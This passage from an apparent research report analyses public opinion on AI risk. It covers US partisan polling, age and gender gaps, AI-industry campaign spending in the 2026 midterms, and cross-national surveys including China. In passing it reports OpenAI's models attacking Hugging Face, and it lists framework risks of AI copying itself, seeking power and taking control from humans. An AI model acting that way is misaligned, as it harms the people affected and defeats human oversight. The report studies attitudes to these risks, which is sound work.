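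The survey would also have to ask about ties to the communities that worry about AI, to allow the comparison from the opening example. If 5% of less able outsiders and 7% of able ones were worried, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 would probably be too small.

Researchers should look for differences in the spread of opinion as well as the average. If AI divides people the way Kahan found climate change did, able people could hold both the most frightened and the most dismissive views, and an average would not show this.

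A single survey would still not show whether people became worried before or after they joined a community. To find out, researchers would have to test the ability of a large group of students when they arrived at university, record what they thought about AI, and ask them again a few years later. If able students became more worried whether or not they had joined a community, ability would be part of the cause. If only those who joined became more worried, and they had been no more worried than their classmates when they arrived, the group's influence would be a much more likely explanation.

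## Party politics and public concern in the United States

Americans' concern about AI doesn't follow party as closely as their opinions about climate change, which you can often guess from how they vote. In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But surveys in 2026 found stronger concern among Democrats, who also had a much lower opinion of AI companies. Many candidates ran against the industry that year. Nearly all of these figures measure general concern, so they show much less about how Republicans and Democrats see extinction-level risk.

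### How the parties came level

The share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Almost all of the rise came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and August 2023. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI has become far more capable. Pew used a longer question in 2021, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but the first survey with the new wording gave 38%, so the new wording doesn't explain the rise.

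The overall share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI held steady while the parties converged. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since the series began, but their share fell nine points after 2023, to 50%. Together, these changes closed a gap of about 13 points in two years.

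Equal figures could mean that the parties' levels of concern had converged, or that one was overtaking the other. Pew's 2026 report breaks the answers down by age and not by party, so it doesn't show which was happening. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. Including those who were somewhat concerned brings the totals to 89% and 78%, so the parties differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they are concerned. Quinnipiac lists independents separately, while Pew counts those who lean towards a party as members of it. People who identify with a party tend to be further apart than people who only lean towards one, so Quinnipiac would probably have found a wider gap than Pew even if opinions had not changed.

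Opinions of AI companies have split more clearly by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, Republicans liked the companies more and Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. This doesn't necessarily mean the parties disagree about AI itself, since a Democrat could happily use a chatbot and still dislike its maker because of its executives' political donations.

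### Does trust follow the party in power?

People may worry less about a new technology when their own party is in charge of it. Pew's surveys fit this idea from 2023 to 2025, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president and Republicans became less concerned while Democrats became more so. The surveys fit less well from 2021 to 2023, when Democrats' concern rose by 15 points under Biden. But concern in the whole population rose by the same amount over those two years, so the arrival of ChatGPT may have outweighed any effect of party.

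The parties differ more about regulation. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Trust therefore depended on the regulator as well as the party. Republicans may have trusted the United States because Trump had just taken office.

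But Democrats may also prefer the EU because it has stricter rules. A single survey two months into Trump's term can't separate these explanations, though asking the same question under a Democratic president could. If trust follows the party in power, the two parties' levels of trust in the US should swap, whereas Democrats who want stricter rules would remain distrustful even under a Democratic president until the rules changed.

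*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, even with their own party in office, as did 77% of Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Annenberg interprets this as a relative lack of polarisation, and AI did draw the most "about the same" answers, at 24%. But the same Democrats and Republicans differed by only seven points on whether AI would be bad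 for the country. When a question names Trump and Harris, many people probably answer based on their opinion of the two politicians.

### Which parts of the subject divide the parties

In June and July, Annenberg interviewed 1,320 people, including 1,241 from the earlier round. Its August topline report (2026) gives the results of both rounds by party.

| | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer |
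|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 39% | 69% | 54% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45% | 38% | 41% | 36% |

All three gaps narrowed by two or three points. With samples of this size, two separate surveys could reliably detect only a change of roughly ten points or more, though interviewing the same people twice makes the comparison somewhat more precise. There is no sign here of the parties moving apart. Opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers running AI systems, rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months.

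The summer survey also asked about AI's effects on particular parts of life over the next ten years.

| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Personal privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
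| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

The parties disagree most about AI's effect on the environment, and they disagreed about the environment long before chatbots. They disagree least about privacy and children, where neither party has an established position to defend. Much of the party difference over AI may therefore come from older disagreements about other issues.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Legislators from both parties often cooperated, partly because neither party was closely identified with the issue and nobody had told them their party's position. Supporters could present a bill as a matter of insurance pricing, for example, and avoid subjects that would divide the parties. This became harder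 as lobbyists organised and proposals grew tougher. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, but the case studies support the same account.

Extinction-level risk could stay out of these disputes for longer, because neither party has traditionally been identified with the issue. It could also become partisan quickly if people came to associate it with one party's regulations or the other party's donors.

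### How little demographics explain

The research group Clearer Thinking looked for a political divide in October 2025 and didn't find one. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, including job losses, deepfakes, weaponised drones and superintelligence. People who worried a lot about one problem usually worried about the others too, so the researchers averaged each person's ratings into a single score. They then tried to predict that score from age, gender, education, income, class, religion, spirituality, knowledge of AI, how urban their area was and three measures of political outlook.

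All of these together explained 8% of the variation in concern. None of the political measures had a significant effect. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. The 8% slightly overstates how much these factors explain, since a dozen irrelevant traits would explain about 3% of the variation by chance in a sample of this size.

The study rules out a large political divide in its sample but would easily miss a small one. The seven-point party gap that Annenberg found on AI's overall impact corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, and with 403 people the study could reliably detect only correlations about twice as large. Using three overlapping measures of politics also makes it harder for any one of them to reach significance. When the researchers examined the 16 problems separately, conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality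 and discrimination, which are again subjects on which the parties already disagreed.

Participants who said they knew more about AI were no more or less concerned than the others. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. In both surveys, people rated their own knowledge, and someone who reads a lot of alarming news about AI may well feel knowledgeable.

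### Age and gender

The largest recent change in Pew's series is among young adults. The table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023, adults under 30 were far less concerned about AI than people over 50. In 2026, they were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, among whom concern had fallen by 12 points. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

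Work is probably part of the reason. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. People looking for a first job have more to fear from this than retirees. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of under-30s thought AI's overall effect on the country would be negative, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Yet the oldest group is the most concerned in Pew's series. A retired person might worry about phone scams that use cloned voices and still expect the country as a whole to be all right.

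Young people don't seem to feel more strongly than older people, either. Quinnipiac found that 35% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) were very concerned, close to the 39% of baby boomers. None of these surveys shows whether young people are especially worried about extinction.

Women are more concerned than men. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women were very concerned, compared with 32% of men, which agrees with the Clearer Thinking result. Women are also more likely than men to be Democrats, so gender explains some of the party gap, but only a little. Even if women made up 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, gender would account for less than two of the 21 points between the parties.

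### Messages about extinction

Campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation have tested which warnings work best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas many would rate everything as important on an ordinary scale.

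Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. In the paper's results section, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, but according to the abstract it came last in every group.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations concerned with AI's effects on society, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. Their test doesn't show which of these explanations, if any, is right. Avoidance of death looks the least likely, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, and appealed especially to Trump voters.

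A ranking also can't show whether the extinction messages had any effect. They might have persuaded many people, but fewer than the messages about jobs did. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can change the theme's score a lot. One odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. The survey also took place nine months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Both liberals and conservatives in the Engagious focus groups later responded well to an account of that attack, so warnings about loss of control may be more persuasive now than they were in 2025.

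The test suggests that a candidate who wants votes will talk about jobs and children even if she privately fears extinction. This fits The Argument's poll, in which few of the voters who expected extinction treated AI as a leading issue.

### Divided leaders

Republican politicians disagree with each other about AI at least as much as they disagree with Democrats. Populists such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri see AI as a threat to workers and families, while technology investors close to the White House, including David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, want as few rules as possible. Hawley has called AI a force "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". In a survey that Toscano and Stone describe, 44% of voters agreed with a longer version of that statement, and 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. A statement by Andreessen had the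 least support. The survey can't show whether the speaker affected people's answers, because the statements differ so much and hardly anyone opposes moral discernment.

The split became visible in 2025, when the party leadership made the first of two failed attempts to block state AI regulation. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ten-year ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Many Republican voters side with the populists. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute campaigns for such rules, so it had an interest in the result, but Annenberg's figures for Republicans are consistent with this finding.

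Democrats are also divided. Unions and the party's left talk mainly about jobs and the power of billionaires. Legislators such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York have written laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Other Democrats have close ties to the technology industry or fear driving it away. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Wiener's safety bill, which leading technology companies and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had opposed. A year later he signed a milder one, but vetoed a union-backed bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

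Some people in both parties have joined the campaign against superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Prince Harry also signed. Republicans and Democrats who heard about the statement from a signatory on their own side would have had a reason to take it seriously. However, none of the politicians who signed was leading a party at the time, and people hear far more from a president than from the signatories of a statement.

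In September 2026, President Trump mostly told Americans not to worry about AI. He said he had no concerns about extinction and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. A loyal Republican could conclude from this that the danger is imaginary, or that it is real and Trump has it under control.

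Before those remarks, most Republican voters wanted more than voluntary promises. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats in a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release.

### Campaign money

Two networks of political committees spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. They used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, has the support of Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter AI rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected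 non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

Both networks support candidates from each party and get most of their money from people in technology who are enthusiastic about AI, so they don't represent the two parties, or people for and against AI. A central dispute is whether Congress should pass a single national law that overrides state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

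| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway, which may help explain why the industry's candidates seem to have done much better. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely fought races in the general election. A committee that backs 48 candidates in safe seats can win nearly all of its races even if it persuades no one about AI.

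The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June, but the race also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

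Individual donations were larger and more one-sided. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in each case mostly to Republicans. Voters who hear about these sums may come to see AI companies as Republican, even if the committees try to appear bipartisan.

### What the November elections showed

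Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping them. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from committees linked to the AI industry.

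Opposition to data centres was common in both parties. More than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, and most Republicans didn't want one nearby but voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, too many to come from one party alone in a closely divided country.

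It is much harder to say whether AI changed any results. CBS News (2026) found that voters ranked the economy and the state of democracy above AI, and that only 38% approved of Trump's performance. Democrats would have done well in such a year even if nobody had mentioned data centres. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost, but they may also have lost because they were Republicans. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned against AI companies with Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

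Extinction played a small part in this. In his victory speech, Georgia's Democratic senator Jon Ossoff accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own creation "risks human extinction". He was attacking the hypocrisy of rich men, a familiar theme for Democrats. If other Democrats copy him, Republicans may start to hear any mention of extinction as an attack on their donors. Some Republicans are moving towards regulation, though. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported with more than $2 million in advertising, won the governorship of Florida after endorsing state AI rules.

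### How leaders could split the public

Most people have little time to study policy, so they rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians and other prominent figures about what their side thinks. The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known account of this in 1992. People who follow the news closely tend to move towards the shared view when leaders of both parties agree, but they move apart when leaders disagree, because they hear both messages and accept mainly their own side's. People who ignore politics change less because neither message reaches them. Once a belief marks party membership, people can hold on to it through identity-protective reasoning, which means reasoning in ways that protect their place in the group.

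In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a harsh welfare policy. When the policy had no party label, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they largely followed their own party, even when its position was the opposite of their usual preference.

Opinion on climate change shows how far partisan divisions can grow outside the laboratory. In Gallup's polls, Republicans and Democrats differed by about four percentage points in 1997 on whether global warming had already begun. By 2008, after a decade in which their leaders had taken opposing positions, the gap was more than 30 points.

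AI looks open to the same process. It was still a low priority for voters in a January survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), and people are easier to lead on subjects they haven't thought much about. But AI differs from climate change because party leaders are still divided among themselves. Republican voters, for example, get different guidance from Trump and Hawley.

The trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* and the Engagious focus groups come close to testing whether voters take cues on AI from political elites, but neither includes a party leader's views. A direct test would give voters the same short warning about losing control of AI and attribute it at random to Trump, to a leading Democrat, to both or to nobody. Everyone would then estimate the chance of extinction by a fixed date. If Republicans' estimates rose when Trump gave the warning and fell when the Democrat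 did, party cues would be shaping beliefs about the risk. The version with both names would also show campaigners whether a joint appeal reassures each side or puts both off.

Repeated surveys could also show polarisation beginning, most clearly if the party gap on Pew's question widened from the one percentage point recorded in June 2025. A ten-point gap that lasted for two or three surveys would be hard to dismiss as noise. If political leaders were causing the gap, it should be widest among people who follow politics closely, and Republicans who had heard Trump's remarks should have become less worried than Republicans who hadn't. Pollsters would also need to ask about extinction separately and report the answers by party, since voters could divide over data centres and electricity bills while still agreeing about the risk of extinction.

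## Differences between countries and regions

A region can have a reputation for fear of AI simply because people who fear it have moved there. People often say "the Bay Area" when they mean the rationalists and AI safety researchers who live there, but the region has nearly eight million other residents, most of whom have probably never heard of LessWrong.

### The Bay Area scene

The economics blogger Noah Smith, an outsider who spent time in San Francisco's AI scene, described it around 2023 in Noahpinion's *AI Techies!*. He writes about youngish people living in group houses in a few central neighbourhoods, an area nicknamed "Cerebral Valley". Many of them build AI. Others are start-up founders, junior investors or amateur philosophers, and he associates the philosophers mostly with effective altruism. They work and go to parties together, so a new friend may also become an investor in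 one's company. Smith heard that one house had tried to admit only AI researchers and founders who had already sold a company, but failed because too few such people were young enough to want housemates.

Smith counts worry about malign AI among the standard beliefs of the San Francisco scene, along with the belief that AI will supercharge the economy. He thinks both help people feel they are at the centre of something important, whether or not either is true. He also suspects that more people in this scene than in earlier technology booms are children of immigrants, mainly from East and South Asia and Eastern Europe.

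The economist Scott Sumner had a similar impression when he visited in 2024. In *Melancholia*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion, he writes that after enough time among AI people, every other city starts to seem like a backwater, and losing every job to machines begins to sound like good news because it would mean the world hadn't ended. He warns that he didn't meet a representative cross-section of people, as he spent several days of his trip at LessOnline, a gathering for people who read and write blogs like LessWrong. A San Francisco resident replied that he had yet to see AI replace any job in significant numbers.

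These impressions from parties and a conference are good evidence that a circle of people worried about AI exists in the Bay Area, but they are almost no evidence of what other residents there think.

### Do other Californians worry more?

Smith thinks the scene has a few thousand members at most. That is fewer than one in a thousand Bay Area residents, so a poll of 1,000 would probably include at most one. Even if all the staff Andrew Trask counted at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams lived in the area, they would make up only about 0.3% of its population. If a poll found Bay Area residents ten points more worried about extinction than other Americans, that would mean the worry had spread well beyond the people who work on AI.

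No pollster seems to have published that comparison. The closest evidence comes from surveys of all of California about general concern, jobs or regulation. In TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), 55% of 1,400 Californians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey the same year. TechEquity campaigns for tighter control of technology companies and worded its question differently, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) also found a lot of anxiety about AI's specific effects in a large survey for the Carnegie Endowment, but they interviewed only Californians.

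A better comparison comes from the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a group of universities that surveys all fifty states. Its AI survey covered nearly 21,000 adults, according to the Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025), and asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. In California, 39% said not far enough and 28% said too far. These figures are close to the national ones of 41% and 27%, which appear in the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

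The other states don't form an obvious pattern either. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that the answers didn't follow the usual divide between Republican and Democratic states. Missouri and Washington had the largest shares who expected too little regulation (48% each), while New York and Tennessee had the largest shares who expected too much (31% each). Washington is home to Microsoft and Amazon, but Missouri has no comparable AI industry. If each state had about 420 respondents, chance alone would put the most extreme of the 50 states five or six points from the average. Missouri and Washington are seven points away, so chance may explain most of the difference.

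Majorities in every state expected AI to affect their jobs within five years, especially in states with large technology industries, such as California and Massachusetts. Some Californians may therefore worry a little more than other people about AI's effect on their work. The Dallas Express' *California Poll* reports that 63% of likely Californian voters in a February 2026 poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. A similar share of Americans (64%) told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, although Pew asked about jobs in the whole country, not in respondents' own industries.

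The simplest explanation for the Bay Area's cluster of people who fear extinction from AI is that they moved there to work with each other. This also fits the effective altruists' own survey, in which fewer than 6% of respondents lived in the area. Ordinary residents could still differ from other Americans on extinction while agreeing with them on regulation, but only a poll with a question about extinction could show whether they do.

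### The most and least concerned countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew surveyed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States, mostly by phone or face to face, and about 5,000 Americans. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question concerns general worry about AI rather than extinction.

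The table shows the five most and five least concerned countries. The last two columns give the share who had heard or read a lot about AI and the share who trusted their own country to regulate it.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard a lot | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% | 37% |
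| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 44% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| Turkey | 26% | 35% | 19% | 19% | 60% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 55% |

Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, so it is misleading to call South Korea the least concerned country. In total, 77% were at least as concerned as they were excited. That share was lower in seven other countries, including Sweden, and lowest in Israel, at 55%. India's low figure is also misleading, because about a quarter of Indians didn't answer the question.

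The market research company Ipsos ran the other large survey of 2025, questioning 23,216 adults in 30 countries that March and April. It didn't ask about extinction either, but it asked separately about excitement and nervousness, so people could report both. Stanford HAI reports that 52% agreed that products using AI made them nervous and 59% that such products had more benefits than drawbacks. People in North America and Europe were generally more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of respondents in either country were nervous. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year.

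Americans were still unusually pessimistic about AI a year later. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse.

### Income, exposure, trust and the English language

Income doesn't explain the differences between countries well. Brazil's income per person is roughly an eighth of America's, yet Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans. Kenya is much poorer than Germany and Japan, but the share of people who are mainly concerned is nearly the same in all three (31% in Kenya, 29% in Germany and 28% in Japan).

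People in richer countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot. Countries where more people had heard a lot were only somewhat more concerned. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between awareness and concern is about 0.36, and it falls to about 0.23 when we leave out people who didn't answer the question about concern. With so few countries, chance could easily produce a correlation that small, so these figures give little support to the idea that hearing about AI makes people worry.

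Within countries, the pattern often reverses. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. Age probably explains some of this, since 59% of Greeks over 50 were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. But the differences between countries probably have some other cause, because exposure to AI is unlikely to make whole countries worried while making the people in them enthusiastic.

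Using AI at work might affect people's concern more than reading about it does. A University of Melbourne survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries found that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. This seems to fit the low concern in India and Nigeria. But the survey was online, and Stanford HAI notes that its Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Most of the Nigerians Pew interviewed in person had heard little or nothing about AI. Measures that cover whole populations show more AI use in richer countries.

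Trust in government looks like a more promising explanation. In Pew's data, countries where more people trust their own country to regulate AI tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned about it. The correlation is about −0.51, so trust could account for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries. Australia is an obvious exception, with high trust and high concern, and Japan is another, with low trust and low concern.

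However, Ipsos also measured trust in government over AI in the same spring, and its results were often very different from Pew's. In Argentina, 33% trusted their government in Pew's survey and 61% did in Ipsos's. In Hungary, 56% did in Pew's and 33% in Ipsos's. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, concern has a correlation of −0.48 with Pew's measure of trust but only −0.22 with Ipsos's. Both surveys asked about much the same thing, so part of the stronger correlation may come from Pew asking the same people about trust and concern. People who feel good about their country may answer both questions more positively. Pew also found that, in 19 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it, possibly because excitement makes regulation seem less urgent.

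In Pew's survey, an average of 46% of people in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain were mainly concerned about AI, against 33% in the other 21 countries. Ipsos also finds these four countries more nervous and less excited than others, and Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes trust in AI as rising around the world except in English-speaking countries. English-language media could explain this pattern if American commentators were spreading fear of AI to countries that share their language. But India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa also have large English-language newspapers, and on average only 26% of people there were mainly concerned. People in Italy, Brazil and Greece were as worried as Americans, although they don't read the news in English.

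Expectations about work fit the pattern better than any of these. In a survey for Google that Stanford HAI also reports, more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds expected it to eliminate jobs. In each of the first five countries, 35% or fewer were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% in the United States and 45% in Canada. This may not explain much, though, because expecting to lose your job to AI is a large part of being concerned about it.

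### Loss of control in cross-national surveys

The figures so far don't measure how many people fear extinction. A June 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues comes a little closer to measuring this. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people with lower incomes were more worried than others.

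Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls, including this one, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. So a worry that sounds like the AI safety community's is common among people outside it. But like American polls about concern, this figure doesn't show how likely people think the danger is. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people consider catastrophic outcomes unlikely. Morning Consult likewise finds that fewer people are concerned about threats to human civilisation than about misinformation, jobs and privacy.

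### What people in China say about loss of control

China has many of the world's AI researchers and several of its leading AI companies. Senior scientists and officials there have repeatedly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that the fear extends beyond California and Oxford.

In July 2023 Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. He and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the technology company Baidu, had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Hinton, Bengio and others in calling for red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without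 explicit human approval.

Official Chinese documents mention the danger too. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and refers to problems of control. A joint declaration with 27 other countries is partly diplomacy, so a document written for domestic use is better evidence of official concern. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose list of future risks includes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, put more emphasis on preventing loss of control.

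It isn't clear how much weight the Chinese government gives to the risk of losing control of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the government requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, so when it asks for controllable AI it may have censorship in mind as well as loss of control. The framework lists loss of control alongside many ordinary risks and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Officials are also promoting AI throughout the economy.

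The scientists' statements are clearer, but they come from a few famous people and don't show what a typical engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek believes. The scientists' views may also reflect outside influence. FAR AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, helped to organise the Beijing meeting, and Chinese researchers read the same English-language papers as researchers elsewhere.

The Chinese public is even harder to assess. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, more than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% expected it to save them time. Stanford HAI obtained these figures from Ipsos, which may not include them in its own published reports. Its chart of trust in government to regulate AI covers thirty countries, but not China. Pew didn't survey China at all. Like the Melbourne survey, Ipsos reaches most respondents online, so farmers and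 older people in the provinces are probably underrepresented.

People may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When they asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. They also ran list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half see one extra statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. By this method, support was between 50% and 70%.

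AI is much less dangerous to discuss than the Party, so survey answers about it are presumably less distorted. But the government has made AI a national goal, and some people will hesitate to call it a threat to humanity when a stranger asks. A list experiment with the extra statement "AI could end human civilisation" would be an easy way to check. Without one, nobody can say whether Chinese people who sound hopeful about AI have considered extinction and dismissed it, have never thought about it, or would rather not discuss it.

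### Hopeful publics and worried researchers

People in much of Asia are hopeful about AI, yet in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who earned their first degrees in Asia gave a higher median chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI than those who earned theirs in Europe or North America. These two findings may be compatible.

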